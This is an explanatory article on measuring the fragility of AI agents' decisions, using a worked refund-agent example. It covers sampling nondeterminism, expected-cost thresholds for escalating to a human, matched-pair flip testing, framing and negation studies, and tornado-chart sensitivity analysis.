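# Measuring how easily an AI agent's decisions flip

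## What it means for an agent's decision to be fragile

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Businesses use agents to edit code, change bookings, answer customers and issue refunds. Many of the decisions involved are close. A decision is fragile when a small change in the wording of a request, the facts, the stakes or even the rounding of a computation would reverse it. Some tools for measuring fragility come from decision analysis, which breaks a choice under uncertainty into options, probabilities and consequences, and others come from direct tests of language models.

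Suppose an agent handles $200 refund claims. It can pay a claim, refuse it, or ask a person, who always decides correctly and whose time costs $20. Paying an invalid claim loses $200, and refusing a valid one loses $300. The agent estimates a 0.93 chance that a new claim is valid.

### How an agent arrives at a choice

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works, and other agents work in much the same way. The program assembles a prompt from the user's request, its standing instructions and a list of tools. The model then produces either a tool call, which is a structured request such as a command to run, or a message to the user. If the model produces a tool call, the program executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times. A message ends the turn, and may report that the work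 is done or ask the user a question.

A decision point is a moment in this loop when the agent commits to one of several actions. Calling the payment tool commits the refund agent to much more than looking up the customer's order history does. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) point out in *Act or Escalate?* that asking for guidance is an option even when nobody has listed it, because an agent that makes a tool call has chosen not to stop and ask. A log of the refund agent's run might show only a payment, even though the agent had three options at that point.

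An agent's choice of action involves random sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every candidate token, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is; at zero, the program should always pick the most likely token. An action usually takes many tokens, often with a stretch of reasoning before it, so the probability of paying is the total probability of all the texts that end in a payment call. Suppose the probabilities are 0.85 for paying, 0.12 for asking and 0.03 for refusing. Then "the agent pays this claim" is shorthand for this distribution, and a single run shows one draw from it. The 0.85 is the probability that the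 agent pays, which is different from the 0.93, an estimate about the claim.

Setting the temperature to zero does not eliminate the variation. For Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sent one request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to the open model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The responses differed because the load on the server varied. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which depends on how many other requests the server is processing in the same batch. With the order fixed, all 1,000 responses were identical. Most commercial services don't give their customers this control. According to Anthropic's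 *Migration guide*, the company's interface rejects any temperature but the default from Claude Opus 4.7 on, and zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models.

### Boundaries and margins

The decision boundary is the set of situations in which two actions are tied, so that a small change decides between them. The term comes from classification, and *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) traces it to Rosenblatt's 1958 work, in which a flat surface divides a simple classifier's inputs into two classes. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step, and *Decision Potential Surface* lists the amount of computing required as an obstacle that earlier attempts to construct its boundary had not overcome. Testers can still get close to the boundary by changing the situation until the choice changes.

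An agent's decision can be "tied" in two senses. Two actions may have the same expected cost, which can be calculated once someone has supplied the probabilities and costs. Or the agent may be equally likely to take either action, which is a fact about its behaviour. In a well-built agent, the two kinds of tie would occur at the same point. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated the accuracy at which each of eight models went from mostly handing decisions to a person to mostly acting alone. This threshold was about 53 percent for GPT-5-mini and about 91 percent for the smaller GPT-5-nano, on largely the same tasks and with no costs stated. For any given pair of costs, at most one of these thresholds can be right. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) raises the possibility that a model may have no consistent threshold, so that the point where it switches changes with every rewording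 of the prompt.

The margin is the distance from a situation to the boundary, and it needs a unit. In money, it is how much lower the best action's expected cost is than the runner-up's. In probability, it is how far the agent's estimate could move before another action became the best one. It can also be the size of an edit to the input, or a gap between token scores. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) defines it as the difference between the highest and second-highest token scores at a given step. If every score moves by less than half that gap, the top token stays on top, even if its score falls while the runner-up's rises. When the scores are nearly tied, even tiny changes can exceed that limit. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) reports that microscopic disturbances caused erratic flips in situations built to have almost equal scores.

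A wide margin in one unit does not guarantee a wide margin in another. For example, an agent may assign nearly all the probability to the token that names the payment tool because it has already concluded in its reasoning that it should pay, even though the evidence in that reasoning barely favoured payment.

### Repeating a choice, keeping it, getting it right, paying for it

Discussions of reliable agents often run together four properties: repeatability, stability, correctness and the cost of error.

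Repeatability means that the same input leads to the same choice. Yagubyan (2026) tested this in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* by running six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, ten times on each of 19 office tasks. The tools were simulations that always returned the same result for the same call, so any variation came from the model. Over 1,140 runs, the agents mostly called the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical. The arguments they passed to the tools, such as search terms and dates, agreed less, at 0.69. The final messages matched word for word less than 5 percent of the time. Different text therefore doesn't reliably indicate a different decision, so a test should compare actions.

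Stability means that a slightly different input leads to the same choice. It isn't always clearly separate from repeatability. The 1,000 requests in He's experiment were identical when sent, but they were processed in batches of different sizes, so in that sense the input did vary. The distinction is still useful because random variation between runs calls for a different remedy than sensitivity to phrasing.

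Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured both properties on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it, and tried five paraphrases of each. In all the models, whether an agent succeeded varied a good deal from run to run. Most coped well with deliberately injected tool failures, but many lost accuracy when only the phrasing of the task changed, with modest improvement in the latest models. The paraphrase score is the success rate under rewording divided by the original success rate, so it measures lost accuracy rather than reversed decisions. It would stay the same if rewording made ten wrong refund decisions right and ten right ones wrong.

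A decision is correct if it was the right choice given the facts, and neither repeatability nor stability implies correctness. Rabanser and colleagues score the repeatability of outcomes on a task as (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, while one that fails every time scores a perfect 1. They designed the score to be independent of accuracy, and they found that smaller models were often at least as repeatable as larger ones. Any test that looks only for flips will miss a consistent error, which is a wrong choice that the agent repeats across runs and variations.

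In Yagubyan's data, repeatability and correctness went together. Where the similarity of tool sequences was at least 0.90, 90.2 percent of runs were correct, compared with 61.2 percent elsewhere. This is some evidence that inconsistency is a warning sign. But part of the link may come from the scoring, because a run counted as correct only if the agent called every tool the task needed, and an agent that sometimes skips a tool also lowers its similarity. Variation in the tools' arguments did not predict failure, probably because most of it was harmless, such as differences in the capitalization of a name. The same may not hold for a refund system, where the amount and even the verdict may be arguments of a single tool.

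The cost of error is what a wrong choice loses. Rabanser and colleagues keep severity out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1 percent. In one of their two benchmarks, which simulates customer service, including refunds and cancellations, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all models. The refund agent shows that repeatability and stability don't determine the cost of error. An agent that refuses every claim is perfectly repeatable and stable, but it loses $300 on each valid claim. If paying and asking have the same expected cost on a claim, an agent that wavers between them would do badly on any test of repeatability, but the wavering would lose nothing on average.

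### Expected cost and when to ask

The expected cost of an action is the cost of each possible outcome times its probability, added up over the outcomes. If the claim is valid with probability 0.93, it is invalid with probability 0.07, and paying has an expected cost of 0.07 × $200 = $14. Refusing costs 0.93 × $300 = $279. Asking costs $20 whatever the truth turns out to be. Paying is the cheapest and beats asking by $6, which is the margin in money. These inputs are the base case, the best single estimate of everything that goes into the decision. Other estimates of the claim's validity give a different picture:

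| Chance that the claim is valid | Pay | Refuse | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | $14 | $279 | $20 | Pay |
| 0.90 | $20 | $270 | $20 | Pay and ask tie |
| 0.40 | $120 | $120 | $20 | Ask |
| 0.05 | $190 | $15 | $20 | Refuse |

If the agent had nobody to ask, the boundary would lie at 0.40, where paying and refusing tie. But it can ask a person for $20, which is $100 cheaper than either option at that point, so the tie doesn't affect its decision. The table also shows that a flip from paying to asking in the base case wastes an average of $6, compared with $265 for a flip from paying to refusing.

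The tie at 0.90 follows from a general rule. Let p be the probability that the action the agent favours is right, E the cost of an error and A the cost of asking. If a right action costs nothing, acting costs (1 − p) × E on average, and asking is cheaper when

A < (1 − p) × E.

Dividing both sides by E gives A/E < 1 − p, and rearranging gives

p < 1 − A/E.

So the agent should ask when its confidence is below 1 − (cost of asking / cost of error). For a payment, this threshold is 1 − 20/200 = 0.90. The base case exceeds it by 0.03, which equals $6 because each hundredth of probability is worth $2 here. A wrong refusal costs $300, so the agent must be at least 1 − 20/300, or about 0.933, sure that the claim is invalid before refusing. It should therefore refuse when the probability that the claim is valid is below about 0.067, pay when it is above 0.90, and ask in between.

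DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that this threshold is the only one that minimises expected cost, provided the agent's confidence is calibrated, meaning that 93 percent of the claims it rates at 0.93 are valid. They also prove that expected cost rises with any systematic bias in the estimates. Suppose the refund agent is overconfident by five points. The true chance that the claim is valid is then 0.88, so paying costs $24 on average, $4 more than asking. The agent still pays, because its estimate of 0.93 makes paying appear $6 cheaper than asking, and nothing in its calculation would reveal the error.

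The reasoning is much older than language models. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Physicians should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without further testing above the upper one, and test in between. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), applied the same idea to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut did nothing when the probability was low, asked the user when it was intermediate, and opened the calendar when it was high.

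Horvitz stressed that such thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unwanted interruption does more harm when the user is deep in another task, so the program should then require a higher probability before acting. Likewise, if the reviewer's time cost $12 instead of $20, the refund agent's threshold for paying would rise to 0.94, and its decision on the same claim, still at 0.93, should flip from paying to sending it to the reviewer.

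Decision analysts have further tools for when the inputs are guesses. A tornado chart ranks the inputs by how far each moves the result, a joint margin measures how wrong all the inputs can be at once before the decision flips, and the value of information is the expected gain from learning something before choosing. Researchers have tried several of these ideas separately on language models, including the asking threshold, but no study seems to have applied all of them to one deployed agent.

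## Choosing what to vary and counting flips correctly

To test for flips, researchers pick decision points, write a matched pair of situations for each, run the agent many times on both, and compare how often it takes each action. Most published tests of this kind put questions or dilemmas to a bare language model, and few run an agent with tools.

### Writing matched pairs

The most useful decision points to test are those with serious consequences, such as the step where the refund agent pays a claim. The tester can take the full prompt from a log as it stood just before that step, including the customer's messages, the order history and the standing instructions, and restart the agent from there. Runs that start from the beginning show what a customer would get, but they mix sensitivity at the decision with the effects of earlier steps. For example, if one wording leads the agent to look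 up the order and another doesn't, the agent decides on different evidence in each run.

The two situations in a matched pair should differ in only one respect. If a rewritten complaint is also twice as long, the length may have caused the flip. Chun and Elkins (2026), in *The Paradox of Robustness*, control for length in a mortgage case. The applicant's credit score is 672 and the rules require 680, so the right decision is to deny the loan. One version of the prompt adds an emotional story of hardship. Another adds a passage of about the same length on a neutral topic such as a botanical garden, so length cannot explain a difference between the decisions in these two versions. A third version raises the score to 700, which should turn the denial into an approval.

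Chun and Elkins wrote nine such cases, on lending, emergency triage and grade appeals, and ran each version 20 times on eight models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The emotional stories changed the approval rate by −0.1 percentage points on average, with a 95 percent interval from −1.7 to +1.4. When the facts changed, the models reached the right new decision 82 percent of the time, and most of the failures came from two grade appeals that depended on whether the student's documents were good enough. This check is needed because a model that gave the same answer to everything would also seem robust to the stories.

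### Which changes should flip the choice

A meaning-preserving variation changes no fact relevant to the decision, so the choice should stay the same. A meaning-changing variation alters a relevant fact, so the choice should sometimes flip. An agent that never flips is also defective, but it would pass any test that uses only rewordings.

Not every relevant change should flip the choice, either. The tester should work out the right action for each version before running anything. For the claim in the base case, with a 0.93 chance of being valid, the costs already given imply the following:

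| Change to the case | Relevant fact changed? | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| The customer writes "I'd like my money back" instead of "please refund me" | No | Pay |
| New evidence raises the chance that the claim is valid to 0.97 | Yes | Pay |
| New evidence lowers it to 0.85 | Yes | Ask |
| The reviewer's time costs $12 instead of $20 | Yes | Ask |

It can be hard to tell whether a variation is relevant to the decision. A hardship story is irrelevant if the refund policy ignores hardship, but relevant if the policy allows goodwill payments. Chun and Elkins point out that a hardship story may also be evidence that a borrower is financially unstable, and they wrote theirs to avoid suggesting this. Features of the agent's environment raise the same problem. *AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep and colleagues, 2026) tested how defaults, suggestions and highlighting affect models' choices.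 An agent might reasonably take a default as a hint from whoever set it up, rather than as mere presentation.

### How many runs it takes

If the refund agent pays, asks and refuses with the probabilities given earlier (0.85, 0.12 and 0.03), two runs on the same prompt will end in different actions 26 percent of the time. A tester who ran each version once would therefore record a flip rate of 26 percent for a rewording that had no effect.

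It is better to compare rates. Suppose the agent pays in 17 of 20 runs on the original claim and in 12 of 20 after a rewording. The payment rate has dropped from 85 to 60 percent, a difference of 25 points. With n runs of each version and observed rates p₁ and p₂, an approximate 95 percent interval for the difference is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

For 20 runs of each version, this gives a range of about −2 to +52 points, so the rewording may have had no effect or a huge one. The same rates over 80 runs each give about 12 to 38 points, which rules out zero. Chun and Elkins calculate that 20 runs per version can reliably detect only a difference of about 44 points. They therefore rest their conclusion mainly on a Bayesian comparison of how well the data fit "no effect" and a real effect. A fall from 90 to 80 percent would matter a good deal to a business paying refunds,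 but an 80 percent chance of detecting it requires about 200 runs of each version.

Small samples also differ by chance. If the true payment rate is 90 percent both before and after the rewording, two sets of 20 runs will still differ by about 7.3 percentage points on average (the usual normal approximation gives 7.6). This is the noise floor, the difference to expect when the rewording has no effect. The tester can measure it directly by comparing two sets of runs of the original prompt.

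When the agent's payment rate falls from 85 to 60 percent, paying is still its most common action, so a tester who goes by majority vote would record no flip. Majority votes can also flip by chance when the agent is nearly undecided. If it pays 60 percent of the time and otherwise asks, the majorities of two sets of 11 runs will disagree 37 percent of the time. It therefore makes sense to report both the change in rates and the change in the most common action.

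### What rewording and framing do

*AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) compared different ways of varying a question without changing its meaning. It tested ten models, mostly small ones such as Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 7B, but also Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, on school arithmetic, competition mathematics and questions whose answers draw on several documents. The models either reasoned step by step or alternated between reasoning and actions. Some variants paraphrased the question or replaced words with synonyms. Others changed only the presentation, by reordering sentences, reformatting the text or inserting an irrelevant sentence. Zhang and Guo call the paraphrases and synonyms "meaning-bearing" because they change the words that carry the content, but all the variants were supposed to leave the right answer unchanged.

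With edits of similar size, the meaning-bearing rewrites changed the final answer 19.7 percentage points more often than the presentation changes did. The rewrites changed it more often in 64 of 68 combinations of model, task and set-up. The gap shrank to 11.1 points without the Qwen models, and to about 1 point on Qwen2.5-14B, which Zhang and Guo had held back to check their findings.

Part of the gap may come from bad paraphrases. A very small model, Qwen2.5-3B, wrote them, and Qwen2.5-7B judged whether they preserved the answer. Ordinary code made the presentation changes and checked that every number and unit was preserved. A garbled paraphrase was therefore more likely to pass the check than a garbled reordering, and it would have counted as a flip. In the run logs for Qwen2.5-14B, paraphrasing mostly left the first action unchanged, but the reasoning diverged from the original from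 the second step on. A test that compares only the agent's first tool call could miss a later flip.

Framing is a stronger intervention than paraphrase, because it keeps the facts but shifts the emphasis. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, built a benchmark called FRAGILE from moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, took the majority of ten answers as the model's choice, and found an average flip rate of 28.6 percent. The rate varied a lot between the three kinds of framing. These are averages over the three models, next to the flip rates that Hwang and colleagues found for plain paraphrases:

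| Framing | Flips after framing | Flips after plain paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Narration that stresses a value, such as safety or open debate | 41% | 20% |
| Short-term consequences for one option, long-term for the other | 30% | 20% |
| Vivid description of one option | 13% | 15% |

Plain paraphrase accounts for a large part of the headline figure of 28.6 percent, and vivid description added nothing to it. Hwang and colleagues aimed each framing against the model's original choice, for example by attaching immediate consequences to the option it had rejected, so the framings are far from a random sample of how people write. The figure is therefore closer to what to expect from a determined opponent than from ordinary customers.

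Some of the framings may also have changed relevant facts. In medical triage, contrasting short-term with long-term consequences flipped 79 percent of Llama's choices. But triage depends on urgency, so a sensible doctor might also change the order of treatment if one option's effects came "right now" and the other's "in the long run".

The largest effects of wording came from negation. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, asked 23 models whether they agreed with a proposed decision in each of 14 ethical dilemmas. They phrased each proposal in four ways: the person should do it, the person should not do it, the goal matters even if it requires the action, and the goal should be given up if it requires the action. They then converted every answer into a verdict on the action, so that disagreeing with "should not" counted as endorsing it. They ran each phrasing 30 times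 and subtracted the lowest of the four endorsement rates from the highest. The difference averaged 52 percentage points overall, 81 for small open models and 36 for commercial ones. The small models endorsed the action 29 percent of the time when the proposal said "should" and 80 percent of the time when it said "should not", which suggests that they largely missed the word "not".

When an index subtracts the lowest of four rates from the highest, sampling noise alone can raise it above zero. If a model endorsed an action half the time under every phrasing, 30 runs of each would still give an average index of about 0.19. Elkins and Chun label anything below 0.2 "robust", so a model with no sensitivity to phrasing could easily score above that threshold. They also tested for sampling noise and found a statistically significant effect of phrasing in 62 percent of the combinations of model and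 dilemma. It is less certain that the phrasings are equivalent. A model might reject giving up a patient's life to avoid a theft without approving of the theft. Elkins and Chun acknowledge that their phrasings may differ in what they imply.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested in both experiments. Emotional stories changed its approval rate by 0.2 points, while its index for negation was 0.71. The lending and triage cases had written rules and a right answer, and the dilemmas had neither. A flip rate therefore applies only to the model, set of decisions and kind of variation tested.

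### Changes that cancel out

In Chun and Elkins's experiment, 2.9 percent of 6,734 matched pairs flipped, about equally in both directions. They attribute this to leftover randomness. But a variation can also have real effects that push different cases in opposite directions, and an average over all cases would hide them.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, found this pattern when they put irrelevant text before exam and trivia questions. They made ten texts of 10,000 tokens each from pseudo-words, random strings of letters that resemble words but mean nothing. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. Each model answered every question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, twice for each of the ten texts. The models did little or no reasoning before answering.

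Let sᵢ₀ be the probability that a model answers question i correctly without added text, and sᵢ₁ to sᵢ₁₀ the probabilities with each of the ten texts. The change on question i is

Δᵢ = (sᵢ₁ + sᵢ₂ + … + sᵢ₁₀)/10 − sᵢ₀.

The average of Δᵢ over all N questions is the change in accuracy, in which gains and losses cancel. Zhang and colleagues define instability as the average size of the change, whatever its direction:

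INS = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δ_N|)/N.

For worst-tail degradation, they sort the questions from the largest loss to the largest gain, take the worst tenth (m questions), and average their losses:

WTD = −(Δ₍₁₎ + Δ₍₂₎ + … + Δ₍ₘ₎)/m.

If irrelevant text raised the chance of a right answer by 20 points on half the questions and lowered it by 20 points on the other half, accuracy would not change, but INS and WTD would both be 20 points.

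Both measures are positive even when the added text has no effect, because instability counts random differences in either direction and worst-tail degradation counts only the worst questions. Zhang and colleagues estimate this noise floor with a bootstrap. They randomly resample the answers given without added text to create a simulated baseline and ten simulated sets of answers "with text". Any instability or degradation in these samples must be noise. They repeat this 1,000 times and subtract the average results from the real measurements. For GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the raw instability was 4.6 points, with a noise floor of 2.2. The raw worst-tail degradation was 20.6 points, with a noise floor of 10.6.

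Substantial effects remained after the correction. All figures in the table below are in percentage points, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model and benchmark | Change in accuracy | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
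| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

Average accuracy changed little in most of the 32 model-benchmark combinations, though Gemini's gain on GPQA was an exception. GPT-4.1's average accuracy on MMLU-Pro did not change, but it fell by about 20 points on the worst tenth of the questions. Web pages and earlier questions and answers had similar effects to the pseudo-words, and even ten tokens of pseudo-words caused some instability.

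The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. When Zhang and colleagues split one model's runs into random halves, the changes in the two halves correlated at 0.73 on average, so the measurements weren't too noisy to show a pattern. A company that has listed the fragile refund claims for one model should therefore expect to make a new list when it switches models.

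Zhang and colleagues also asked whether a model's uncertainty predicts which questions will change. They measured uncertainty as sᵢ₀(1 − sᵢ₀), which is highest when the model gets a question right half the time. Its correlation with the size of the change was 0.66 in one raw estimate, but that estimate used the same baseline runs for both quantities, so their random errors were linked. With separate runs for each, the correlation was 0.21. That is modest, though with so few runs per question it could hardly have exceeded about 0.43. Uncertainty had almost no correlation with the direction of the change. If the same holds for agents, a tester should look for flips among the claims that the refund agent already decides inconsistently, but can't use that inconsistency to predict whether a rewording will make the agent more or less likely to pay.

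These tests used exam questions rather than agent actions, and most agents reason before they act. When GPT-4.1 reasoned step by step, its instability on MMLU-Pro fell from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation fell from 19.7 to 6.4. Even at high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did much worse on some questions. The formulas also work for an agent if s is the probability of taking the right action. If the right action is unknown, s can be the probability of paying, but then only INS makes sense, because paying less often is not necessarily worse.

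### Comparing runs in pairs

Rates are easy to compare when an agent has two or three possible actions, but long runs with dozens of tool calls need a more general measure. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) score the similarity of every pair of runs from 0 to 1 and average the scores. This average, called a U-statistic, is an unbiased estimate of how similar two new runs would be on average.

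In the simplest version, a pair of runs scores 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they don't. Suppose the refund agent paid in 17 of its 20 original runs and asked for help in the other 3. Of the 190 possible pairs, 136 are two payments and 3 are two requests for help, so the agreement is 139/190, or 0.73. After the rewording, with 12 payments and 8 requests, it is 94/190, or 0.49. These figures measure repeatability within each version. To measure the effect of the rewording, the tester pairs each original run with each reworded one, and 228 of those 400 pairs match, or 0.57. If the rewording had no effect, this figure should be close to the average of the other two, 0.61. Raj and colleagues base a significance test on comparing agreement between versions with agreement within them. The gap here is small, which is consistent with the wide interval for 20 runs.

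They also propose a test of whether agreement is perfect. It is less useful, because a single mismatch is enough to fail it and almost any agent will eventually produce one.

Raj and colleagues tried their measures on two working agents: Codex with GPT-5-mini, and OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, with Kimi-K2. When they reworded instructions or added noise to them, the agents' results usually agreed on success or failure, with scores of 0.75 to 0.90. Changes to the environment did more damage, which a tester who varied only the wording of requests would have missed. In one variation, the agent had to fetch the description of a software bug from a simulated issue tracker instead of reading it in the prompt. Kimi-K2's success rate fell to 25 percent and its agreement to 0.61. It used much the same mix of tools as before (a similarity of 0.93) but in a different order (0.55). In another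 variation, the tools used XML instead of JSON (both common formats for structured data), and Kimi-K2 failed almost every task because it wrote malformed XML.

However, agreement on success or failure is a crude measure of decisions, because two runs that fail in different ways count as a match. For the refund agent, a run that asks the reviewer a needless question would match a run that refuses a valid claim.

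### Errors that more runs don't fix

A flip rate counts all flips equally, although some cost far more than others. In the base case, a rewording that switches 10 percent of runs from paying to asking, at $6 each, costs $0.60 per claim, while one that switches 3 percent from paying to refusing, at $265 each, costs $7.95. Ranking by flip rate would put the cheaper problem first. Testers can avoid this by counting each type of flip separately. Raj and colleagues offer a version of their measure that gives more weight to differences late in a run, reasoning that an agent should have settled on a course by then. Weighting by money would suit refunds better, but they did not test that.

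Many experiments use a language model to judge whether a variation preserved the meaning, and the judge's mistakes are another source of error. If 5 percent of rewordings accidentally change a relevant fact and the agent correctly changes its decision, that adds 5 points to the flip rate, more than all the flips that Chun and Elkins observed. For FRAGILE, GPT-4.1-mini scored how well each framing preserved the facts, from 1 to 5. A framing passed with a 3, which allows for one or two added or missing peripheral details, though most scored well above that. Judges can also disagree about results. When Zhang and Guo had a second model re-judge 1,486 decisions from *AgentDiff*, its agreement with the first was only 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. By the second judge's verdicts, meaning-bearing rewrites had the larger effect in just 20 of 36 combinations. A tester of the refund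 agent can read the action from the log of tool calls, but people who know the refund policy should still check a sample of the variations.

The choice of cases can also distort the result. Elkins and Chun chose dilemmas without an obvious answer, whereas the lending and triage cases in their other experiment had clear rules, and the flip rates differed accordingly. Claims close to the decision boundary are suited to finding out what makes an agent flip, but estimating how often it flips in use requires a random sample of real claims.

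Picking cases after seeing the results can make an agent's decisions seem easier to flip than they are. Suppose a tester runs each of 100 refund claims 20 times in each of two versions, the agent has a 90 percent chance of paying every time, and the tester reports the ten claims with the largest drop in payments. Those ten will show an average drop of roughly 17 points purely by chance. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in a second estimate of worst-tail degradation by using half of the runs to select the worst questions and the other half to measure them. A tester can do the same with refund claims by choosing the most fragile ones from one batch of runs and reporting only their results from a second batch.

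## Ranking the inputs that move the choice

Whether the refund agent should pay a claim depends on estimates that could be wrong: the chance that the claim is valid, the loss from paying an invalid one and the cost of the reviewer's time. To decide which estimate to check first, decision analysts use a tornado chart, which ranks inputs by how much each one can change the result. Testers can rank the inputs to an agent's behaviour in the same way, but no formula gives the result, so they have to run the agent to find out what each input does.

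### Building the chart

The first step is to choose a result. For the refund agent, a good choice is the lead of paying over asking, which is the cost of asking minus the expected cost of paying:

lead = $20 − 0.07 × $200 = $6.

The agent should pay while the lead is positive and ask once it turns negative.

*Decision Analysis for the Professional* (McNamee and Celona, 2008) sets out the remaining steps. The analyst gives each input a base value, a low value and a high value. The true figure should have a 10 percent chance of being below the low value and a 10 percent chance of being above the high one. The analyst calculates the result with every input at its base value, then recalculates it with one input at its low value and again at its high value, keeping the others at base. The difference between the low and high results is that input's swing. The analyst repeats this for every input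 and draws the swings as horizontal bars, with the longest at the top, so that the chart narrows downwards like a tornado.

Suppose an invalid refund might lose the company only $50 if it gets the goods back, or as much as $350 if the payment encourages more false claims. The other two inputs have narrower ranges:

| Input | Range | Lead at low end | Lead at high end | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
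| Loss from paying an invalid claim | $50 to $350 | +$16.50 | −$4.50 | $21 |
| Chance that the claim is valid | 0.89 to 0.97 | −$2 | +$14 | $16 |
| Cost of the reviewer's time | $15 to $25 | +$1 | +$11 | $10 |

The first two bars cross zero, so an error in either input could reverse the decision. The reviewer's cost can't reverse it alone, because paying stays at least $1 ahead of asking across the whole range. The $300 loss from a wrong refusal has no bar, because it affects neither paying nor asking. It would have to fall to about $15 before refusing became as cheap as paying.

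McNamee and Celona's example illustrates why the result should be a difference between options. A maker of medical instruments is deciding which product to develop, and McNamee and Celona chart each product's value separately. Growth in selling prices has the third-longest bar for the most valuable product, but learning that growth rate in advance would be worth nothing, because the same product is best however fast prices grow. The market share of one type of instrument barely affects the leading product's value, yet learning it would be worth $700,000 because it strongly affects the runner-up's. A chart of the gap between the two products would have better indicated which inputs could change the choice.

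McNamee and Celona compare the inputs' importance by squaring the swings and dividing each square by their sum. They use squares because an input's variance is proportional to the square of its swing, and the variances of independent inputs add, at least for small variations. For the refund decision, the squares are 441, 256 and 100, so the loss accounts for about 55 percent of the uncertainty in the lead, the chance of validity for 32 percent and the reviewer's cost for 13 percent. In most of the larger problems they have seen, three or four inputs account for 80 to 90 percent of the uncertainty.

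A bar that crosses zero also doesn't show how likely a reversal is. If every value in the range were equally likely, the loss would exceed its break-even point of about $286 in 21 percent of cases, and the chance of validity would fall below 0.90 in about 13 percent. *Javelin Diagrams* introduced a version of the tornado chart that shows the probability of a reversal for each input.

### How the ranges decide the ranking

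The chart can change even when the claim stays the same. Suppose the company checks its records and finds that an invalid refund loses between $150 and $250. The lead then varies only from $9.50 to $2.50, so the top bar drops to the bottom of the chart and no longer crosses zero. If instead the reviewer's time might cost as little as $13, the bottom bar crosses zero too.

A bar's length depends on both how strongly the result responds to an input and how uncertain that input is. Each extra dollar of the reviewer's time raises the lead by a dollar, while each extra dollar of loss lowers it by only seven cents. The loss still tops the original chart because its range is thirty times as wide.

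An analyst can get almost any ranking by choosing the input ranges. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) warn that analysts may adjust the uncertainty in the inputs until the output looks acceptable, and recommend checking for this. The base values can also be skewed, since McNamee and Celona note that they often come from overly optimistic or pessimistic business plans.

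The chart also uses only the two ends of each range. *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026) notes that the chart therefore can't reveal a nonlinear relationship, whereas a spider diagram can, because it plots several values of each input. The refund lead changes linearly with each input, so the chart misses nothing there, but an agent's behaviour may be less regular. If an agent pays nearly all refunds up to $500 and almost none above that, testing only $50 and $1,000 would show that the amount has a huge effect, but not where the change occurs. *Spiderplots versus Tornado Diagrams for Sensitivity Analysis* recommends using a tornado diagram to summarise many inputs and a spider diagram to examine a few in more detail.

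### What varying one input at a time misses

When several estimates are wrong at once, a one-at-a-time analysis can understate the risk in two ways, which Clemen and Reilly distinguish in *Making Hard Decisions*. One is that small changes can add up. Raising the cost of the reviewer's time to $15 alone leaves a lead of $1, and a loss of $250 alone leaves a lead of $2.50. Together they make the lead −$2.50, so the agent should ask.

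Inputs can also multiply each other's effects, as the chance of validity and the loss do here:

| Chance that the claim is valid | Lead if the loss is $50 | Lead if the loss is $350 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | +$14.50 | −$18.50 |
| 0.97 | +$18.50 | +$9.50 |

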